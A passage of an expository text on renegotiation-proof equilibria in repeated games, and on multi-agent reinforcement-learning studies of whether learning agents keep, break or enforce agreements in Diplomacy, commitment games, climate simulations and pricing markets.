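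| | Customer keeps the agreement | Customer breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Supplier breaches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaching, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep the agreement than if both breach. If they traded only once, both would breach. If the relationship has no known end, they can plan to keep the agreement until someone breaches, and then to breach forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this plan the Grim Strategy.

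A party that breaches gains 2 this month and loses 2 in every later month. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so keeping the agreement pays if δ is at least 1/2. Now suppose a party also loses F when it first breaches, perhaps because it forfeits a deposit. The immediate gain falls to 2 − F, and keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ (2 − F)/(4 − F)

With F = 1, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough. If F is 2 or more, even a discount factor of 0 is enough.

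### Why the parties would rather forgive

After a breach, the Grim Strategy gives each party 1 a month when they could still have 3, so both would gain by starting again. A supplier that expects to start again can deliver cheap parts in June, collect 5, and go back to 3 in July.

Farrell and Maskin argue that the original plan is inconsistent. The parties cooperated because they believed they could have a relationship worth 3 a month, and they still can after one breach. Economists often assume that parties will talk at the start and choose a good equilibrium. If so, they should be able to do the same after a breach.

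An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never calls for a plan that is worse for both parties than another plan it contains. The Grim Strategy fails this test because both parties prefer its plan before any breach to its plan after one. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989, calling it internal consistency.

The test is weak because it only compares plans within the same equilibrium. An equilibrium in which the parties breach every month, whatever happened before, passes because it contains only one plan. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter standard. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would ever be better for both parties, including during a punishment.

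### A punishment that pays the victim

The parties can repair the threat by making the punishment profitable for the victim. If the supplier breaches in June, it has to deliver good parts in July while the customer withholds payment. The customer gets 5 and the supplier gets 0, and they return to normal in August. The supplier would like to be forgiven in July, but the customer would lose 2 by forgiving it.

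Breaching must not leave a party better off, and a party that has breached must be willing to accept its punishment. In July, the supplier could deliver cheap parts again and get 1 instead of 0. The plan deters this by restarting the punishment if it does.

With one month of punishment, a breach gains 2 now and costs 3 next month, so the punishment deters it only if δ is at least 2/3. With two months, a breach costs 3δ + 3δ², which is enough to deter it if δ is at least about 0.46. But the supplier then has to wait two months for its next 3. It accepts the punishment only if 3δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.58.

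| Months of punishment | δ needed to deter a breach | δ needed to accept the punishment | δ needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A longer punishment is therefore not always better. The parties could also toss a coin after each month of punishment to decide whether it continues. At δ = 1/2, this punishment is just severe enough to deter a breach and just mild enough for the supplier to accept, so the threshold is the same as for permanent punishment. Farrell and Maskin report van Damme's similar general result that renegotiation-proofness does not raise the discount factor needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

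A breach penalty also helps here. With F = 1, one month of punishment works whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for the Grim Strategy with that penalty.

This plan is also strongly renegotiation-proof. The parties' total payoff falls from 6 to 5 during the punishment, but no other outcome of the game would make both better off. If they could pay each other, the supplier could pay to end the punishment, and both would be better off.

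Farrell and Maskin generalise the repair to other two-party games. An agreement that gives the parties payoffs v₁ and v₂ can be weakly renegotiation-proof if they are patient enough and each can be punished without leaving the other worse off. Punishing party 1 requires a pair of actions that gives party 2 at least v₂ and keeps party 1 below v₁, even if party 1 makes its best reply. Punishing party 2 requires the same with the roles exchanged. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) shows that one step of the proof contains an error but that the condition is still sufficient.

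### When punishment has to hurt both

In some games, it is hard to punish one party without hurting the other. Farrell and Maskin compare two cartels, each with two firms that have no production costs. In one, the firms choose how much to produce, and in the other, they choose prices and customers buy from the cheaper firm. If the firms are patient and cannot renegotiate, they can share the monopoly profit in any proportion that gives both something. Weak renegotiation-proofness rules out the most unequal splits. Each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit when the firms choose quantities, and about 32% when they choose prices.

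The price-setting cartel is more restricted because a firm can usually undercut its rival. Any fixed price that earns the rival a good profit also lets the punished firm take almost all of that profit. The rival can prevent this by choosing its price at random, so the punished firm doesn't know how low to set its own.

A similar restriction can force a compromise between an adviser and a decision-maker. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, consider a politician who depends on one official for information about a series of decisions. The two disagree about what to do, but the politician later learns whether the official told the truth. By threatening to ignore the official forever after one lie, the politician can get full information and use it entirely as they wish. But after a lie, both would want to cancel the punishment.

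To survive renegotiation, a punishment must leave the politician at least as well off as before. That is impossible if the politician is already getting the best possible outcome. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium comes close to that outcome. In the efficient equilibrium that is best for the politician, the official can tell the truth and the politician can choose a policy partway towards what the official wants. Because the politician gives up some of the benefit in normal times, it is possible to reward the politician when the official has to be punished.

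### Agreements that always have a better alternative

The price-setting cartel has weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria, but it has no strongly renegotiation-proof one if the firms are patient enough. Its punishments require random prices, which waste some of the monopoly profit. During such a punishment, both firms would prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. But that agreement also requires wasteful punishments, during which both firms would again prefer a different agreement.

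Such cartels will not necessarily collapse. But the firms could at some point jointly want to replace any agreement they reach, so the theory gives no firm prediction of what they will settle on. Farrell and Maskin accept that their strong test may be too demanding, because an equilibrium can fail it when compared with an alternative that is not credible either.

Bernheim and Ray respond by allowing the parties to reject an attractive alternative if a chain of similar objections leads from it back to their original agreement. According to Farrell and Maskin's summary, some set of agreements always meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, only cyclic behaviour meets it at some intermediate discount factors.

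Pearce (1987) took a different approach, which Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) developed further. Pearce allows a punishment that hurts both parties, unless they could switch to an arrangement that even at its worst moment would be better for both than the punishment. The idea is that parties who always forgave a breach could not sustain the agreement they want to return to.

Suppose the supplier and customer punish a breach by both breaching for a while. At δ = 0.9, one month of this lowers a party's payoff by 1.8 in present value, slightly less than the 2 it gained from its breach. One month plus a one-in-eight chance of another is enough to deter a breach. Under weak renegotiation-proofness, the parties would call off this punishment because both prefer to cooperate. Under Pearce's test, they can carry it out, because any arrangement without a punishment this severe would give them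 less than full cooperation. Farrell and Maskin report that the loss from Pearce's form of renegotiation disappears as the parties become very patient.

Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes work with Bruno Strulovici in which they also look for the shortest workable punishment. In a price-setting cartel, a shorter price war is a weaker deterrent, so each firm needs a larger share of the profit to stay loyal. The shortest possible war is the one at which these minimum shares add up to the whole profit. Each firm's payoff is then proportional to what it could gain by cheating. This can reward a firm for cutting its costs, because lower costs make cheating more profitable. But in a joint project where cheating means not contributing, a party with lower costs has less to gain by cheating and may get a worse deal.

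### What happens if the talks fail

These tests assume that if both parties prefer another plan, they will adopt it. The tests do not model bargaining, so the parties cannot disagree about the new terms. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) adds a negotiation, with payments, to every round. The parties always agree on the best plan available to them, but its value depends on what they would do if they failed to agree, which may be wasteful, as in a strike.

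Their solution, contractual equilibrium, rests on three assumptions, which Miller and Watson (2023) explain without much mathematics in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*. First, if the parties agree to switch to a plan that their equilibrium already contains, they carry it out. Second, they can also switch to the best of the equilibria that meet the other two assumptions. Third, if one party rejects an offer, what happens next does not depend on who made the offer or what it was, which Miller and Watson call no-fault disagreement. The parties can still treat each other differently because of an earlier breach.

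*A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, a 2009 draft by Miller and Watson, applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma. Their method gives a definite answer for the supplier and customer if they have equal bargaining power. Suppose the supplier breached in June. If July's talks fail, it is supposed to deliver good parts while the customer withholds payment, so the customer gets 5 and the supplier 0. The supplier could get 1 by delivering cheap parts instead, so it must expect an extra 1 in later payoffs for complying. That 1 comes out of the customer's later payoffs, so the gap between their payoffs shrinks from 5 to 3.

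The talks don't fail, because the parties can raise their total from 5 to 6 by going back to normal. Each gets half of that gain, so the gap between them stays at 3. The new terms are worth an average of 4.5 a month to the customer and 1.5 to the supplier, and the supplier can pay the difference as a lump sum. By breaching in June, the supplier gains 2 but loses 1.5 a month from July, so it will keep the agreement if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Permanent punishment would work at 0.50, so in this case the parties have to be slightly more patient if they can renegotiate.

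A contractual equilibrium exists at every discount factor when each party has a finite number of actions, and all contractual equilibria of a game give the same total payoff. That total may be lower than the parties could achieve if they were unable to renegotiate, even if they are very patient.

Bargaining power can greatly affect how much effort an agreement sustains. In Miller and Watson's example, a worker who supplies effort e bears a cost of e², and the firm gains e + e², so their total gain is e. No court will enforce a bonus. At δ = 0.5, subgame-perfect equilibria can sustain an effort of up to 1. But when the bonus is due, the firm can bargain over it. If neither side has anything to gain elsewhere, the worker can get at most a share of the total equal to their bargaining power, so effort is 0.5 when the two are equally strong and zero when the firm has all the power. This is a form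 of hold-up, and a firm with all the power would earn more if it had less.

Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, add terms that a court will enforce. In their main example, a worker and a manager sign a contract that requires mild monitoring this month and intense monitoring in all later months. At the start of the next month, they replace it with the same contract, so monitoring is mild again. Intense monitoring is costly, but the prospect of it if talks fail gives the worker stronger incentives. The parties therefore benefit from the harsh terms without having to carry them out. In this model, better courts always make it easier to enforce the rest of the agreement through future dealings, much as the penalty F does in the prisoner's dilemma.

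### When a good proposal backfires

In *Contestable Norms*, Safronov and Strulovici (2018) drop the assumption of no-fault disagreement. They imagine two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who each get 0.5 from an unproductive relationship but could each get 1 by cooperating. Ann can propose the change, which takes effect if Bob accepts. But Bob will refuse if he expects refusal to lead to a future worth 2 to him and nothing to Ann. Ann foresees this and doesn't make the proposal, even though both know that a better agreement is available and that they could carry it out.

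Safronov and Strulovici show how bad a lasting arrangement can be when the parties are patient and can make proposals often. Each party must get at least what it would get if the other chose its favourite outcome from those that give both at least what they can secure alone. The customer's favourite such outcome gives the supplier 1 a month, and the supplier's favourite gives the customer 1. So the two can remain stuck at any payoffs above 1 each, however often they could propose something better.

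The parties are better protected if they want the same thing. Suppose their favourite outcome gives each of them 1, and either could be held to zero. If δ is 0.99 a month and there is a 10% chance each month that one of them can make a proposal, neither can be held below about 0.83. More frequent opportunities to propose raise this minimum. But if the parties can also pay each other, bad arrangements may survive again, because the parties can fine whoever makes a proposal and give the money to whoever refuses it.

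In Miller and Watson's model, payments help the parties reach the best plan available. The difference comes from what a refusal can trigger. No-fault disagreement seems reasonable for two firms whose managers treat a rejected offer as ordinary business, but less so where people regard the proposal itself as an offence. Safronov and Strulovici give the example of people who lose status for questioning a tradition.

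The old agreement may also still matter after the parties replace it. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which either party can insist at any time on returning to the original rules. A supplier that has breached might then be afraid to accept forgiveness, because the customer could pretend to forgive, cheat the supplier, and invoke the old rules, under which neither party is punished when both have departed from the plan. The original punishment can therefore survive because neither party trusts an offer to cancel it.

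### When it costs money to negotiate

Renegotiation can also prevent the parties from reaching an agreement in the first place. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli, 1999) adds a participation cost to Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. Before each round, both parties decide whether to pay it. If either doesn't, both wait for the next round.

Suppose the surplus is $100, δ is 0.9, and each side pays c dollars a round to take part. Anderlini and Felli prove that the parties can reach an agreement only if 0.9 × (100 − 2c) is at least c, so c can be at most about $32. If each side has to pay $35, they never agree, even though a deal would leave them $30 better off in total. Neither side can recover what it paid to take part, and the other side has no reason to take that cost into account when it makes an offer.

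If taking part costs each side only $5, there are equilibria in which the parties agree at once. The party that makes the first offer can get anything from $19 to $95 of the surplus. But there are also equilibria with delays of any length, and one in which neither party ever takes part.

Even immediate agreement depends on a wasteful threat. Suppose the parties expected to agree in every round, whatever had happened before. The proposer would then offer the responder just enough to make it accept rather than wait. But the responder could also wait by staying away, which would save it $5. So it will come only if staying away has some further consequence, such as a long breakdown in talks. Once someone has stayed away, though, both parties would rather negotiate than go through the breakdown.

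Anderlini and Felli represent the freedom to escape from wasteful punishments by letting the parties forget the past with some probability after each round. Parties who forget still know the date and that they have not agreed, but not why, so they can't punish a party for staying away. If the probability of forgetting is high enough, the parties never agree and lose the whole surplus, however small the cost of taking part.

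This extreme result depends on who makes the offers. In another version, both parties pay their costs and then toss a coin to decide who will propose. Anderlini and Felli show that agreement is then possible whenever each side's cost is at most $50. If each side's cost is $35, each can expect $15 from negotiating now, which is half of the surplus, minus the cost. Waiting a month would be worth only $13.50. Both therefore have a reason to come even if nobody would punish them for staying away, so agreement does not depend on a threat that renegotiation could remove.

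### Does the freedom to renegotiate help?

Permanent punishment does harm only if it is triggered, but real parties can trigger it by mistake. Suppose that in 5% of months one of the two is wrongly blamed for a breach, each equally often. With permanent punishment and δ = 0.9, the supplier and customer each get an average of about 2.4 a month, because a false alarm eventually ends their cooperation. With the two-month punishment that compensates the victim, they each get almost 3. Renegotiation improves efficiency here because it rules out a threat that would do lasting damage and leaves one that deters breach just as well.

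Renegotiation helps when the parties want much the same outcome, since they can agree to replace a bad arrangement. It lowers efficiency when only a mutually harmful threat would deter a breach, when a strong party can use the talks to avoid giving a promised reward, or when the parties need a threat to get each other to negotiate. In these cases, the parties would do better if they could commit in advance not to reopen the agreement. A breach penalty can partly replace such a commitment if the breaching party has to pay it even if the other side forgives the breach.

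Some evidence suggests that renegotiation also affects how people feel about their promises. In the experiment in Krupka, Leider and Jiang's *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, which used a game based on trust, most people made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost to themselves. Successful renegotiation made people more trustworthy, yet many never tried to renegotiate, although they had nothing to lose strategically by asking. Krupka and colleagues test the explanation that an accepted request strengthens the norm of keeping promises and a rejected one weakens it. Models in which people care only about future payoffs leave this effect out.

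## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to keep or to break agreements?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that bring higher rewards. When several agents learn in the same environment, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others are learning.

Reinforcement-learning agents resemble the parties in bargaining theory because they pursue only their own reward, unless a designer adds another goal. But they learn mostly from situations they have experienced, rather than by reasoning their way to an equilibrium. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so agents may learn to keep an agreement without learning how to respond when someone breaks it.

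### An early test in Diplomacy

Much of the later work follows a study of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and each tries to capture most of the supply centres. Players can negotiate before each turn, but the rules do not enforce their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) added two kinds of contract to agents that had learned to play without communicating. A peace contract forbids two players from moving into each other's territory in the next turn. The other kind specifies exactly what each player's units will do.

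To choose a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times and estimates how each contract would change both players' chances of winning. It compares contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the one with the largest product of the two players' gains over having no contract. Suppose each player has a 14% chance of winning without a contract. A contract that raises both chances to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9, while one that raises them to 20% and 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6, so the agent prefers the first.

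When contracts were binding, agents that specified exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%.

Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break contracts. One type of deviator signed contracts and ignored them. A more sophisticated type, the conditional deviator, assumed that its partner would comply and chose the best reply, whether or not the contract allowed it. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always complied. Their breaches went unpunished because their victims kept signing new contracts with them.

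Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make the deviator lose. After a breach by player j, a sanctioning agent i chose the move that maximised

V_i − αV_j

Here V_i is the agent's own chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's, and α is the weight on reducing V_j, which was 1 in the experiments. Suppose one move would give the agent and the deviator a 20% chance each, and another would give them 18% and 10%. An agent that maximized only its own chance of winning would choose the first. A sanctioning agent scores the first move 0 points and the second 8, so it chooses the second.

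When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents. The deviators had provoked retaliation early in the game by breaking contracts for small gains.

A more patient deviator, which complied until the immediate gain from a breach was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough, did better. Kramár and colleagues tuned these two thresholds against six sanctioning agents. The best version with peace contracts kept 99.8% of its agreements. It won 53.1% of the few games in which it broke one. The breach came on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. Over all games, this version won 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent. If every game had one winner, it would win about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%.

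The sanctioning population was not fully stable, partly because a sanctioning agent could gain this small advantage by copying the deviator. Another reason is that punishing a deviator lowers the sanctioning agent's own chance of winning, by two percentage points in the example above. The deviator loses ten, and the other five players gain twelve between them, so each player would prefer someone else to punish. The agents sanctioned because their designers built them to, so the threat was not credible in the strict sense. Kramár and colleagues call the result a near-equilibrium and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

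The agents could not renegotiate a punishment, because a sanctioning agent never forgave a breach. They also learned little during the experiment. Their playing strategies stayed fixed, and the patient deviator adjusted only its two thresholds. The result is good evidence that sanctions make frequent breach unprofitable in this game, but it does not show that agents would learn to impose sanctions themselves.

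### Agreements that agents cannot break

Later researchers avoided the problem by making breach impossible. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) introduced Markov commitment games. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other agents' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment carries out the plan if everyone commits; otherwise, all the agents act freely.

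This changes the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhu and colleagues' version, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player can propose to cooperate, commit only if the other player has proposed the same, and otherwise defect. Against this strategy, a player that proposes to defect is refused and gets −2, while one that proposes to cooperate gets −1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. It doesn't depend on the players dealing with each other again, because neither can change its action after the other has committed.

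Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit, and what to do without a deal. Most simple methods treat the other agents as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, instead calculates how a small change in an agent's proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit and, in turn, the agent's own reward. This lets an agent learn that offering to cooperate makes its partner more likely to accept. The calculation requires the other agents' decision rules, but in a decentralised version each agent estimates them.

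Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so agents may never discover the better one. One version of the method therefore penalises an agent during training if the joint plan would leave any agent worse off than acting independently would. Agents can still refuse a plan, but they no longer make proposals purely out of self-interest.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. They learned to defect when they had no joint commitment, as did agents trained independently without any means of commitment. Another comparison used a mediator that recommended actions to maximise the players' total payoff. It came second when trained without constraints, but with constraints it settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

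Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which no single-round agreement could benefit both players. If only one player yields, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. But if they take turns yielding over two rounds, each gains 1. The agents learned to do this once they could commit to several rounds at a time. If breach had been possible, the player that gained 2 in the first round would have had a reason not to yield in the second.

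A larger test used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a shared pool. The pool then grows by half and benefits everyone, including members that contributed nothing. The last column of the table assumes that each member can contribute 1 and that the group shares the pool equally.

| Agents | Joint plans accepted | Total payoff | Total payoff if all contributed |
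|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

Agents nearly always agreed, but the larger groups missed part of the available surplus. The total for five agents is almost exactly what four contributors and one free rider would produce. With four contributors, each gains 0.2 and has a reason to accept the plan, but with only three, each would lose 0.1 and refuse. The average for ten agents is also close to the payoff with seven contributors, the smallest number at which contributors gain. These averages show that agents can nearly always agree and keep every agreement without reaching the largest total payoff. Free riding may explain the shortfall, but the averages do not prove it.

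Agents can also bind themselves through contracts with payments. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), agents can agree in advance to transfer reward under specified conditions. In the supplier and customer's prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who cheats pays the other 2.5. Cheating a cooperative partner now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a cheat also brings 2.5, more than the 1 each gets if both cheat and their payments cancel. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other does.

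An agent can still take the penalised action, as it can under a leveled commitment contract, but the contract is unbreakable in the sense that the agent cannot refuse to pay. Because the payment is automatic, the parties also have no planned punishment that they could later agree to cancel.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, if agents can observe everything relevant and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises their total payoff. As in the ultimatum game, an agent that can propose terms and keep the extra gains has a reason to maximise the surplus. They also show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total payoffs even when agents can observe less. They test their training method in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

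The theorem describes equilibrium behaviour, which agents still have to learn. Zhu and colleagues tested the training method associated with *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the earlier version of this work. In their prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on mutual defection. Zhu and colleagues say that the method could not find an acceptable contract without a hand-designed set of options. They developed a competing method, and a different set of contracts might change the result. Still, the test shows that agents can fail to find a good binding contract even when they are able to sign one.

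### A fixed price for breach

Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* that a simulation can make climate agreements unbreakable by removing the choices they forbid. For example, a country that has agreed to a mitigation rate of at least 20% can then choose only rates of 20% or more. Real countries usually cannot make their agreements unbreakable, and Zhang and colleagues consider this approach less realistic than letting countries observe breaches and learn to punish them.

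Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tried an intermediate approach. Their simulation follows four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. Each year, pairs of countries propose how much effort each should make to reduce methane emissions. The countries then accept or reject these proposals and choose their climate policies. A country that does less than the highest level it has accepted pays a fixed penalty, however small the shortfall. No country receives the money. The countries can make new agreements every year, but they cannot waive or renegotiate the penalty for a breach.

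Without a penalty, each country has a reason to rely on the others' efforts. If all four make the same moderate effort and the damage from warming is medium, each has a total reward of −21.78. If one reduces its effort, its reward rises by 0.09 to −21.69, while the reward of each of the other three falls to −21.87, a combined loss of 0.27.

The table shows the results of three training runs at each penalty level. Rewards are negative because they measure the costs of climate damage and climate policy, so a number closer to zero is better. The rewards exclude penalties for breach.

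| Penalty | Collective reward | Peak warming | Average accepted effort per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539 to 1.560°C | Not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470 to 1.483°C | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467 to 1.473°C | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467 to 1.476°C | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Agreements without penalties did worse than the equal-effort plan, which has a collective reward of −87.12. Adding a low penalty was enough for agreements to beat that plan, although countries broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. The total penalties imply a penalty of only about 0.01 per breach. The medium penalty eliminated breaches and produced about the same collective reward.

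The high penalty also eliminated breaches, but the countries avoided ambitious promises, and at least one accepted no commitments at all. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that excessive penalties discourage participation. The small toolmaker might refuse a contract with full damages for a similar reason, but it fears a loss it cannot control, while a country in the simulation can always avoid the penalty by making the promised effort. Agents that are still learning, though, sometimes choose too little effort by accident, and repeated large penalties could teach them to avoid promises before they learn to keep them. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

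The accepted promises do not fully explain the climate results either. Peak warming was almost the same under the medium and high penalties, although the countries promised much less under the high one. The experiment used four identical countries and only three runs per setting, so its evidence that breach costs affect both compliance and participation is stronger than its evidence about which penalty is best.

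The countries could in principle have punished free riders without a formal penalty, because they could observe one another's past commitments and emissions, and their training weighted later rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. But they knew the year, and the simulation always ended in 2085. A country has no later cooperation to lose in the final year, which can weaken the incentive to cooperate in earlier years too.

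### Agreement without a credible punishment

When no outside body penalises breach, agents have to learn both how to cooperate and how to respond if cooperation fails. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) tested whether pairs of agents that often agree have learned both. Their model represents organisations such as the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where a proposal passes unless a member vetoes it.

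Two agents take turns making either a modest or a demanding proposal. The other can support it, stand aside and let it pass, or veto it. A proposer gets 1.25 if a demanding proposal passes and 0.50 if a modest one does. The responder gets 0.25 by standing aside on a demanding proposal and 0.40 by vetoing it, so vetoing earns the responder 0.15 more in the current round.

The agents can still gain from an informal agreement to let each other's demanding proposals pass, though no contract prevents either from breaking it. After a first veto, the agent that vetoed proposes in the next round but can make only a modest proposal. It would then get 0.50 instead of 1.25, so its loss from breaking the agreement is 0.75β, where β is the discount factor of 0.9 times the probability that another round takes place. The agent has a reason to keep the agreement if this loss is at least 0.15, which requires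 a probability of at least 22%.

A veto of a modest proposal starts a punishment phase, in which the agents are supposed to veto demanding proposals. If a proposal passes during this phase, they have a 65% chance of returning to normal. A responder that vetoes a demanding proposal gains 0.15 immediately but gives up that chance, which is worth about 0.65 × 0.75β. The punishment is therefore worth carrying out only if β, the probability of another round, is at most about 34%.

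The agreement and its punishment are both credible only when this probability is between 22% and 34%. In a longer relationship, the agents have more to lose from a breach, but also more to gain by abandoning the punishment. Parties in renegotiation theory face a similar temptation, but here a single responder can start the return to normal without negotiating.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained 1,000 pairs of agents for two million rounds at each of many settings. Each agent estimated the reward from each action in each situation, updated its estimates from experience, and usually chose the action with the higher estimate. The researchers took each agent's most likely action in every situation as its rule, then checked whether either agent could gain by departing from its rule. A limited check covered only situations that arise when both agents follow their rules, while a full check covered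 every possible situation, including punishment and responses to proposals that the pair never normally made.

The results for relationships with a 96% chance of another round depended heavily on the agents' initial estimates:

| Initial estimates of reward | Rounds that ended in agreement | Pairs that passed the limited check | Pairs that passed the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95.1% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
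| Positive | 76.6% | About 86% | 38.0% to 39.3% |

Pairs that started with zero estimates agreed more often, but almost none had a fully credible set of rules. Agents with high initial estimates may have tried more of their options because untested actions looked promising. Pairs that started from zero spent only 0.1% of their final training rounds in the punishment phase, so they had little chance to correct mistaken estimates there. Van Elteren and Kleshnina consider this a likely contributor but did not isolate it from other causes.

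More training helped, but slowly. Among 100 pairs whose initial estimates were zero, none passed the full check after two million rounds, but 26% did after 200 million. When the probability of another round was at most 83%, 35% to 53% of pairs passed after two million rounds. However, no pair at those settings had two agents that let demanding proposals pass.

To see what happens after a disagreement, van Elteren and Kleshnina restarted each trained pair in the punishment phase. They compared it with an identical copy that restarted in ordinary play, using the same sequence of random numbers for both. The agents could choose any available action and continued learning for another 2,000 rounds. These are the results for pairs that started training with zero estimates and had a 96% chance of another round:

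| | Restarted in punishment | Restarted in ordinary play |
|---|---|---|
| At least one veto before the first episode ended | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Agents whose rules for punishment changed | 28.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Agents whose rules for ordinary play changed | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Later rounds in which a proposal passed and the responder stood aside | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The disturbance changed many agents' rules for punishment but had no visible effect on how often they later agreed in this way. Most often, the agents that changed their responses let a demanding proposal pass that they would previously have vetoed. After 100 disturbances, 18.6% of agents would veto the proposal they themselves would make during punishment, compared with 38.8% of the undisturbed copies. Repeated disputes had therefore weakened the threat of a veto, but the rate of this kind of agreement remained at 83.6% in both groups.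 The effect largely disappeared when agents began with positive estimates, so it is not a general property of learning agents.

Even when a credible rule existed, the agents did not keep it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina started 600 pairs with the correct estimates for the agreement and its punishment, at settings between the 22% and 34% limits. All the pairs abandoned the rule within 300 rounds. The equilibrium condition assumes that both agents know the true value of each choice, but agents continue to experiment as they learn, and chance variation in their rewards can make another action look better.

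A different division of roles can make the threat credible in longer relationships. During punishment, one agent keeps making demanding proposals while the other makes only modest ones. The first agent loses nothing by enforcing the punishment. In this respect it resembles the victim in a renegotiation-proof agreement, who is compensated for a breach. Depending on the setting, up to 52.2% of trained pairs learned the main features of this arrangement. But when the chance of another round was 96%, only 75 of the 1,000 pairs did, and none of them passed the full check.

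Van Elteren and Kleshnina also show mathematically how flexible proposals can undo a punishment. Suppose a proposal of size x gives the proposer x and costs the responder x, and a veto costs the responder 0.5. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agents again take turns proposing. They threaten to punish any departure by passing only meaningless proposals forever, which give both agents nothing. Not vetoing costs the responder x now but lets it gain x in the next round, and the two keep alternating. The responder's discounted total is −x/(1 + 0.8), which is no worse than the 0.5 loss from a veto if x is at most 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so the threat can support proposals up to that size.

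But if the proposer can choose any x during the punishment, it can ask for 0.5. The responder will accept because a veto would cost it just as much as accepting and would not change what follows. The proposer gains 0.5 instead of nothing, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment. Limiting the agents to the original proposal or a meaningless one restores the threat. Without this limit, they can still agree on proposals of 0.5 in every round, but they lose the threat needed to support larger ones.

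### How clever a breach can punishment deter?

A punishment that deters an obvious breach can still fail to deter a better-planned one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examines pairs of agents that learn to set prices for competing firms. Earlier work by Calvano and colleagues found that such agents often learn to charge high prices and to retaliate when one undercuts the other. The agents have no formal agreement, but a price cut resembles a breach of a cartel agreement, and the rival's response determines its cost. The agents cannot negotiate a return to high prices, although they may learn to go back to them.

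In the standard test, the researcher forces one agent to cut its price for a single period, then lets both agents respond. The audit confirms the earlier finding that this cut is usually unprofitable. But it also calculates the most profitable plan against the same rival, which may involve several price changes. On average, the agents earn about a sixth less than they would by following that plan. They keep prices high partly because they have not learned how to profit from breaking the arrangement.

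*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) provides better evidence of learned deterrence, in a simulated market where agents try to trade at low cost. The study forces one agent to deviate in its first trade, then compares the outcome when the other agent ignores the deviation with the outcome when it responds as it has learned to. The deviator loses more from the response than it gained by deviating. During training, deviations became more frequent until about episode 18,000 and then declined, as one would expect if the agents were learning that deviation led to punishment.

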